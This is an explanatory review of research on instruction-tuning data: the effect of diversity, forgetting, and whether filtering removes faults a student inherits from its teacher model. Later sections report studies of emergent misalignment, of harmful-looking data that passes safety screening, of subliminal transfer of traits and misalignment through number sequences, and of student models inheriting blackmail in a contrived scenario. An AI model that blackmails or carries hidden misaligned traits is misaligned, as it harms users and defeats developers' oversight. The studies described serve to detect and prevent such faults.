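Most of these measures were designed for instructions, but students learn mainly from the answers. In *From Macro to Micro*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) varied instructions and answers separately. They gathered 117,000 instructions and had a single 70-billion-parameter Llama model answer them all, which kept the quality fairly even. From these, they built fixed-size datasets ranging from the least to the most varied they could achieve. They measured variety by topic, by tag, and by the number of distinct moderately rare tokens. The student was Llama 2 7B.

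These are the fitted gains in the student's score between the least and most varied datasets, where a score of 50 means a tie with a model trained on a random 10,000:

| Variety in | 10,000 examples | 20,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics of instructions | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Tags of instructions | 4.9 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| Tokens of instructions | −5.5 | −2.8 | −1.8 |
| Topics of answers | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
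| Tags of answers | 3.6 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Tokens of answers | 5.4 | 6.7 | 10.1 |

More varied topics and tags helped a little, and the benefit from varying the instructions shrank as the datasets grew. Varied vocabulary hurt in the instructions but helped most in the answers. Longer answers contain more different tokens, and answer length correlated more strongly with the score (0.73) than token entropy did (0.58). To check whether length explained the benefit, Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with answers of about 500 tokens each, and the benefit remained.

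The researchers' explanation is that varied tokens prevent overfitting. But the clear relationship disappeared when they counted whole words instead of the student's own tokens. This is hard to reconcile with their explanation, because a set with varied tokens should usually have varied words too. The model that wrote the answers also judged the students, so it may have scored students higher if they copied more of its vocabulary, although the researchers report that other judges agreed with it.

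### When a few good sources win

The strongest evidence against variety for its own sake comes from Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*. They ran more than 1,000 experiments to find the best way to build reasoning data, changing one step at a time. In each experiment, they trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, normally on 31,600 examples, and tested it on eight benchmarks in maths, programming and science.

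The study compared 27 sources of programming questions, 21 of maths questions and 14 of science questions. DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the answers, so differences in the results reflect the questions. The student averaged 58.8 on the maths tests with the best source of maths questions and 38.6 with one of the weakest. The good sources had no obvious feature in common, and included both human-written and model-written questions.

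Taking questions from the best one or two sources in a domain worked better than mixing the best 8 or 16. Guha and colleagues present this as a result against optimising for diversity, but quality changed too, because a mixture of 16 sources has to include mediocre ones. The experiment shows that extra variety didn't make up for weaker questions, but leaves open whether variety helps when the questions are equally good, which is what Jung and colleagues tested. Using a single source also doesn't eliminate variety, since the programming puzzles from Stack Exchange, one of the best sources, differ from one another.

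Other results from the project also go against common advice. None of the many filters for wrong or poor answers improved the student significantly. Collecting up to 16 answers per question was an effective way to enlarge a dataset, even though it adds no new questions. QwQ 32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1 despite scoring lower on the same tests. Filtering questions did help when a language model rated their difficulty or when the filter kept those that drew long responses.

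Reasoning data may need fewer sources than chat data. A solution can run to thousands of tokens and show the teacher trying a method, finding an error and starting again. Those habits carry over from one problem to the next, so a few thousand hard problems may provide most of the practice a student needs. Chat requests have less in common, and training on competition problems won't teach a model how short a condolence note should be. The choice of tests also affects how much variety appears to help. The OpenThoughts benchmarks cover the same three domains as its training data, and in Jung and colleagues' experiments, variety helped less on familiar kinds of problem.

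### Average and worst-case answers

An average score can hide the effect of variety. If a dataset lacks one of twenty equally common kinds of request, failing completely on that kind lowers the student's average by only 5%, but users who make those requests get nothing useful. Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Data Diversity Matters for Robust Instruction Tuning*, therefore looked at each student's worst answers separately. Their selection method, QDIT, repeatedly adds the example that most increases a weighted sum of quality and facility location. They compared it with random sampling and with selection by quality alone on five datasets, using LLaMA 7B as the student.

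A reward model scored the student's answers. Selecting training data for variety as well as quality, rather than quality alone, raised the average score by 1.5% and the score on the worst tenth of answers by 5.2%. The best answers hardly changed. This is what one would expect if variety mostly fills gaps in the training data.

Bukharin and colleagues also report that selecting by quality alone can lower worst-case performance below that of random sampling. In comparisons judged by Claude 2, this happened on the hardest tenth of requests for two of the five datasets. The difference was negligible for LMSYS (1.052 against 1.057 for random sampling) but larger for Alpaca (0.873 against 0.931), where adding variety raised the score only to 0.924. The hardest tenth is probably fewer than 100 requests, so these figures are noisy. By the reward model's scores, quality selection improved the worst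 answers on all five datasets, but a reward model was also used to choose the training examples for four of them.

The effect is clearer on DROP, a test of reading and arithmetic. The student scored 26.2 after training on 10,000 random examples from UltraChat, but only 17.0 after training on the 10,000 with the highest quality scores. Selecting for both quality and variety raised the score to 26.7. The quality filter had evidently removed something useful for this test that facility location kept.

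### Protecting rare knowledge during training

Even varied data can make a student forget. Daras, Papachristou and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient LLMs*, fine-tuned Qwen3 base models on about 21,000 examples from the instruction data behind Olmo 3, which combines 21 sources. The 4-billion-parameter model became much better at following instructions but lost nine points on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. Instead of changing the data, they changed the training loss:

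$$-\log p_\theta(y)+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(p_{\text{base}}^{(T)}\,\big\|\,p_{\theta}^{(T)}\right)$$

The first term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the next token, $y$. The second is a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, that is 0 when the student's predictions match those of the original base model. Both sets of predictions are first adjusted by a temperature $T$, which raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results. At the usual setting of 2.5, probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 become 0.64, 0.25 and 0.11. This reverses the sharpening that preference training causes, and it gives more weight in the penalty to tokens that are unlikely but possible under the base model. The penalty still allows the student's most likely answer to change.

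In practice, the method applies the penalty on a quarter of the updates in place of the ordinary loss, and training takes about 10% longer. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model:

| Training | IFEval | TriviaQA | PopQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 45.5 | 60.4 | 18.4 | 43.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.3 | 51.4 | 14.8 | 36.4 |
| With the penalty | 71.0 | 57.5 | 18.1 | 42.2 |
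| With a temperature for each source | 77.1 | 55.6 | 16.7 | 43.4 |

The penalty recovered most of the lost knowledge but made the models somewhat worse at following instructions. Setting the temperature separately for each source fixed that problem but lost some of the recovered knowledge. On eight benchmarks, the single-temperature version beat ordinary fine-tuning by an average of 8.0% to 20.3%, depending on model size. Much of this gain comes from avoiding the damage ordinary fine-tuning does, since the base models, before any fine-tuning, also beat the ordinary fine-tuned ones by 5.7% to 9.1%. The temperature matters less than matching the base model. For the smallest student, matching it at a temperature of 1 gave an improvement of 17.0%, compared with 20.3% at 2.5.

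For reasoning data, the improvement was only 3.5%, and matching at a temperature of 1 made the student worse. Daras and colleagues didn't try the method on a dataset with a whole domain missing. The method would probably help the student retain the base model's knowledge of that domain, but the base model can't provide examples of how an assistant should answer questions about it.

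## Whether filtering removes faults inherited from the teacher

A student model trained on a teacher's answers can inherit the teacher's faults along with its skills. Alpaca's short answers were a mild case, but a student could also inherit a tendency to help with dangerous requests. Many developers rely on quality control to keep such faults out, deleting the examples that show them and training on the rest.

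Habits that get through filtering may stay in the finished model. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* (2026) compared the released Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only supervised fine-tuning after pre-training. Each pair behaved very similarly on tests of cheating, unsafe answers and needless refusals, so the later stages of training had apparently changed little. The researchers warn that this may not be true of other companies' models.

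### How a habit can survive deletion

Suppose a teacher often tells upset users that their feelings are valid, and a developer deletes every answer containing those words. The filter will miss milder cases such as "Anyone would be hurt by that", from which the student model will learn nearly the same thing.

The habit may also be spread thinly over the whole dataset. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 examples, 100 blatant ones might each push the student towards the habit by 1 unit, and the other 9,900 by 0.1 units each. The blatant examples would contribute 100 units and the others 990, so deleting every blatant one would remove only about 9% of the total.

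Or the base model may already have the habit as part of a character it can play. *Emergent Misalignment and the Anthropic Dispute* describes this idea, the persona selection model, and credits it to Marks and colleagues (2026). In pre-training, a model learns to imitate many characters, and later training brings out one of them, the assistant. Each training answer is evidence about what kind of assistant would write it. Imagine 1,000 ordinary answers, each 1.005 times as likely to come from an assistant with the habit as from one without it. Together they favour the assistant with the habit by $1.005^{1000}$, or about 147 to 1. If the dataset also has 50 blatant examples, deleting them doesn't change the odds from the ordinary answers.

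A better filter would catch more of the mild cases, but it would do little about a habit that is spread thinly across many examples or that the base model already has.

### Seven behaviours in Olmo 3

In 2026, Rosser and Lee, supervised by Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, tested how well deletion works on real fine-tuning data. They started with Olmo 3 7B after mid-training, a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning that concentrates on maths, code, instructions and reasoning. They trained it on 25,000 examples, about 1% of the model's own fine-tuning data. To save computation, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

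They chose seven behaviours that seemed to increase with fine-tuning: using bold and other formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, citing ethical frameworks, leaning liberal, favouring the Chinese government's positions, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests while suggesting something else. For each, they asked the student 100 questions and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the answers.

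They then used four methods to score every training example for how much it might contribute to each behaviour. An LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, read each example and scored it from −5 to 5. A gradient method called EKFAC estimated how much each example had influenced the student's answers to a set of questions. An activation method measured how fine-tuning had shifted the numbers a model computes internally as it reads questions that bring out the behaviour, then looked for training examples on which these numbers had shifted in the same direction.

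The remaining method was a probe, a simple classifier that also uses activations. A larger Olmo model wrote some answers that showed the behaviour strongly and others that showed the opposite, and the probe learned the direction $\hat w$ that best separates them. The score of an example $x$ is

$$s(x)=\hat w^{\top}\big(h(x)-\mu\big)$$

where $h(x)$ is the example's average activations and $\mu$ is the average over the training set. An example scores highly if it lies far from the average in the direction of the behaviour, whatever its subject.

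For each behaviour and method, Rosser and Lee deleted the top 10% of the examples, retrained the student from the same starting point, and compared it with a student that had lost a random 10%. They also tried deleting 25%. Targeted deletion had a reliable effect only on refusal, and for the other behaviours it was generally no better than random deletion. Deleting the examples the probe ranked highest seemed to reduce the use of ethical frameworks, but that student also scored like the mid-trained model on all the other behaviours, so the training had probably gone badly.

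The result for feelings is especially surprising because only about 50 of the 25,000 examples (0.2%) contain "valid" together with a word such as "feeling" or "concern". Each 10% deletion removed 2,500 examples, yet the student told users that their feelings were valid just as often.

Editing the data didn't work either. When the researchers stripped the bold markers from the training examples, the student used bold in as many answers as before. Missed markers probably don't explain this, because a program can find every one. But the examples presumably still contained headings and lists, which may be enough to make the student use bold.

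The researchers also trained one student only on coding problems and another only on reasoning and science problems. Most of the behaviours still appeared, including the liberal lean and the habit of presenting both sides, although few coding problems can have involved politics. Bold formatting and validating feelings were less prominent, and refusal didn't increase. When the researchers added the 25% of examples that the judge or the probe had linked most closely to refusal, the coding student began to refuse. Refusal therefore did depend on particular examples, which would explain why deleting examples worked on it.

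### Habits the student already had

Some of the seven behaviours may not have come from fine-tuning. The mid-trained model gave a usable answer only 14.5% of the time, compared with 49% after the reduced fine-tuning and 98% for the published Olmo 3 model. Unusable answers can hide a behaviour, since a model that wanders off the subject can't present both sides of it. When Rosser and Lee counted only usable answers, or started the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay", its behaviour moved closer to the fine-tuned student's. The gap closed completely for some behaviours, but a reasonable gap remained for bold formatting, feelings and refusal.

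Fine-tuning may therefore have taught the student to answer questions consistently, and the liberal lean came with the answers. Filtering the fine-tuning data can't remove a habit the model learned at an earlier stage. Olmo 3's mid-training data includes the Tulu 3 instruction data, from which part of its fine-tuning data derives, so the model may already have learned from an example that the filter later deletes.

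To check this, the researchers repeated some of the tests on the model from before mid-training, which needed four times as much training to become a coherent assistant. Filtering then worked somewhat better, especially for feelings when they deleted 10% of the data. This supports the idea that part of the habit came from mid-training. But students that showed less of a behaviour were often worse assistants overall, which could make a filter look more effective than it was.

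The model's existing character doesn't fully explain the result for feelings. In another test, the researchers cut off the published model's answers just before a behaviour appeared, then had both that model and the mid-trained one continue them. The results suggest that fine-tuning taught Olmo 3 both to validate feelings and to refuse, but deletion reliably removed only the refusals. Mild cases or a thinly spread habit seem more likely explanations.

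The experiment used a small sample of the data, LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, and seven behaviours that the researchers picked by hand. It also didn't test whether the teachers that wrote the answers, QwQ 32B and DeepSeek-R1, showed those behaviours. It is therefore better evidence about filtering fine-tuning data in general than about filtering out faults inherited from a teacher.

### A planted fault

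To make sure that their methods could work at all, Rosser and Lee planted a fault. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations from UltraChat. Training on a narrow kind of bad advice can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The student trained on the full mixture gave misaligned answers 18.72% of the time. The researchers then used each method to choose 6,000 examples to delete:

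| Method | Bad examples deleted | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0% | 18.72% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| Gradients (EKFAC) | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Activations | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| LLM judge | 97.3% | 0.00% |
| Known source labels | 100% | 0.00% |

Deleting examples based on the judge's scores removed the fault entirely, although 163 of the bad examples stayed in the data. The judge's prompt differed from the main experiment's only in its description of the behaviour, so a badly designed prompt is unlikely to have caused the earlier failures. This test was much easier, though, because the fault came only from one half of the data, which was all on one subject.

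EKFAC found slightly more of the bad examples than the activation method did, but deleting the examples it flagged left twice as much misalignment. Some bad examples evidently do more harm than others. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much each harmful example contributes to emergent misalignment. Filtering on those estimates could make the misalignment much stronger or weaker, and a simple rating of how harmful each example looks also identified important ones. The estimates worked best on the model used to compute them and only partly carried over to other models.

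### Faults that filters can and can't reach

Filtering has also reduced a fault that arose unintentionally. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) reports that during preference training, OLMo 2 7B became more likely to comply with harmful requests if they included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The training set had 378,000 pairs of answers, each with one answer marked as better. Deleting the 30,000 pairs that a probe ranked highest, about 8% of the set, reduced harmful responses by 63% without lowering scores on maths or instruction following. The probe cost about $30 to run. A gradient method cost $320 and an LLM judge cost $500, and both reduced the fault less.

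This success gives some reason to be less pessimistic about filtering, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers knew exactly which fault they were looking for. In the highest-ranked pairs, the answer marked as better complied with a harmful request and the other refused, so the fault was explicit in the training data.

Removing knowledge of a narrow subject may also be easier than removing a habit such as hedging, because a model can pick up the habit from almost any text but can learn technical details about a virus, for example, only from texts that contain them. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* filtered dangerous biology out of a model's pre-training data, then trained the model on 300 million tokens of papers on that subject. The model still did noticeably worse on a test of the subject than one trained without the filter.

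Filtering is harder when harmful data looks harmless. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) finds that examples with very different content can push a model's parameters in similar directions, and uses those directions to find ordinary-looking data that weakens safety. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), language models try to predict which examples will cause misalignment. The test used 1,000 UltraChat examples that had already passed content moderation. Training on data filtered by these predictions increased misalignment the least in all four student models, although filtering with a classifier that didn't use the predictions did equally well in one. Deleting half the examples at random gave the worst result in three of the four, so the benefit didn't come from having less data.

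Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic found that training data can pass safety screening and still make a small model misaligned (*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, 2026).

*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) studies synthetic records of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. In one dataset, the teacher had been prompted to include harmful actions. Removing those actions didn't remove the misalignment from the students. Without such a prompt, the students' misalignment depended on which model had generated the data. The researchers suspect that the tendency spread through details such as the choice and order of tool calls, but they have no direct evidence. The students' MMLU scores didn't drop, so a developer who checked only a knowledge test would have missed the problem.

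### Changing the teacher on 734 prompts

If a trait depends on which model wrote the answers, a developer could keep the prompts and change the teacher. Engels and Nanda tried this at Google DeepMind in June 2026. They took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on several sets of answers. One set was the original answers from QwQ 32B and DeepSeek-R1, and the others came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1.

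The study looked at three traits of Gemini models. The first was date confusion, in which the model doubts that it is really 2026. This was measured with 800 prompts asking for summaries of documents dated 2026. The second was negative emotion after a user repeatedly tells the model it is wrong. The third was blackmail in a contrived scenario that gives the model an opportunity for it.

The student showed date confusion and blackmail when it trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, but not when it trained on the original answers to the same prompts. Since only the answers had changed, they must have caused most of the difference. With Kimi and GLM as teachers, the student's rates also tended to follow the teacher's. Negative emotion, however, fell when the researchers switched from Gemini's own fine-tuning data to Olmo's prompts, and with those prompts it hardly depended on the teacher.

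The researchers next looked for the prompts responsible for date confusion. In 734 of the 10,000, either Gemini's answer or the original one mentioned a date. They trained four more students, treating these prompts differently from the rest:

| The 734 date prompts | The other prompts | Date confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Original answers | Present |
| Deleted | Original answers | Absent |
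| Original answers | Gemini's answers | Absent |
| Deleted | Gemini's answers | Present |

Changing the teacher on about 7% of the prompts was enough to add or remove the date confusion, while deleting those prompts had almost no effect. Changing the teacher on a random 7% would have made little difference, since date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share when the two sets of answers were mixed at random.

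Blackmail followed the same pattern with 540 prompts that led to role-play. The researchers think Gemini often blackmails because it tends to play along with a story, and that the student inherits this tendency. The evidence is less clear than for date confusion, because almost every change they tried affected blackmail. Even using Gemini's answers to just 89 prompts about safety raised the blackmail rate. The student trained on the original answers was also slightly less likely to notice the chance to blackmail, so ability may explain a small part of the difference.

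These results are preliminary and come from one student model. A reader who replied to Google DeepMind's post quickly tested three open models and found date disbelief in two Gemma models, also from Google, but not much more than in a Qwen model. The reader asked the researchers to publish the 800 prompts, which would make the finding easier to check.

### Subliminal learning

A student can inherit a trait even from data that has no visible connection to it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and kept only those that matched a strict format. A student trained on these numbers chose owls as its favourite animal much more often than before. The same happened with other animals, trees and misalignment, and when the teacher wrote code or mathematical reasoning instead of numbers. Neither LLM classifiers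 nor the researchers reading the data could reliably detect the traits.

The effect depends on the teacher and student having the same starting parameters. Cloud and colleagues prove that one small enough training step on any output from the teacher moves such a student towards the teacher. The reason is easiest to see when the student minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Let $\Delta_T$ be the small change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait, and let $J$ describe how the outputs on the training inputs respond to changes in the parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. A training step of size $\eta$ changes the student's parameters by $\Delta_S=\eta J^{\top}J\Delta_T$, and so

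$$\Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2\;\ge\;0$$

The product on the left is positive when the two changes point in broadly the same direction. It can't be negative, whatever the training inputs are about. The argument fails if the student starts from different parameters, because its outputs would then differ from the teacher's for many other reasons. The argument also covers only one small step, so it doesn't predict how strong the effect will be after ordinary fine-tuning.

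Experiments fit the theory. Students trained on numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano picked up its preferences if they were based on the same model, but not if they were based on Qwen2.5. Preferences did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint.

Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured the size of the effect within a model family. They weakened a teacher's tendency to refuse, had it answer harmless prompts, and trained a student of the same model on the answers. They then gave both models 100 harmful requests and calculated

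$$\tau=\frac{S_w-S_0}{T_w-T_0}$$

Here $T_0$ and $T_w$ are the shares of requests that the normal and weakened teachers answered unsafely, and $S_0$ and $S_w$ are the shares for their students. With Qwen2.5 7B, the teacher's share rose from 4% to 92% and the student's from 6% to 60%, so $\tau$ is 54/88, or 0.61. With Llama 2 7B, $\tau$ reached only 0.32, and the student hardly changed until the teacher was badly damaged. The experiment has no control with a teacher altered in some unrelated way, so part of the effect may come from training on a damaged model's text.

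Subliminal learning probably doesn't explain the Gemini results. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash have different starting parameters, yet date confusion and blackmail still passed from one to the other. The student showed less date confusion than its teacher but more blackmail, so it didn't simply copy the teacher. Changing the 734 answers that involved dates removed the trait, which shouldn't have happened if a hidden signal ran through all of Gemini's answers, so what is in those answers about dates seems to matter.

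The trait survived when Google DeepMind's researchers deleted those 734 prompts, so something in the remaining answers must still have produced it. The researchers can't tell whether the student generalised from milder cases or inferred a whole character from Gemini's answers. The three traits responded differently to the same changes, which doesn't fit well with a simple version of the character explanation, in which the student just becomes more like Gemini.

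### Replacing answers instead of deleting them

Deleting faulty answers can leave the student with no example of how to answer a certain kind of prompt, so its behaviour there depends on what it learns from the other examples. A replacement answer shows it what to do instead. In the invented example with 1,000 ordinary answers, deleting the 50 blatant ones left odds of 147 to 1 in favour of an assistant with the habit. If the developer instead replaces those 50 with answers that are each 1.2 times as likely to come from an assistant without the habit, the replacements together shift the odds against the habit by a factor of $1.2^{50}$, or about 9,100. The overall odds become 62 to 1 in favour of an assistant without the habit.

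Replacing faulty answers instead of deleting their prompts also preserves domain coverage. Deleting every prompt that involves a date or role-play would leave a gap in the data, much as the AlpaGasus filter did with code. When the answer to a difficult instruction was wrong, He and colleagues kept the instruction and rewrote the answer.

The same idea worked in preference training. When Goodfire's researchers deleted the pairs that the probe ranked highest, harmful responses fell by 63%. Reversing the labels on those pairs instead reduced harmful responses by 78%, with a small loss in mathematics. Deleting the data from the four worst of the twenty models that had written the answers reduced them by 84%. If a fault comes mainly from a few teachers, a developer may not need to find the individual examples.

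Changing the teacher has its own difficulties. The developer has to find a model that lacks the trait and is good enough at the task, and the student may inherit that model's habits instead. For example, Olmo 3's developers may also have brought in GPT-4.1's habits when they replaced old chatbot answers with new ones from that model. The developer also has to work out which prompts to change. Prompts about dates are an obvious place to look for the source of date confusion, but few people would have guessed that role-play prompts mattered for blackmail.

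A light edit may not remove a trait either. Removing the bold markers left the rest of each Olmo answer unchanged, and the student still used bold. In the Gemini experiment, a different teacher wrote the whole answer, so the reasoning, tone and assumptions changed along with the visible habit. Neither experiment tested whether the original teacher could remove a trait by rewriting its own answers.
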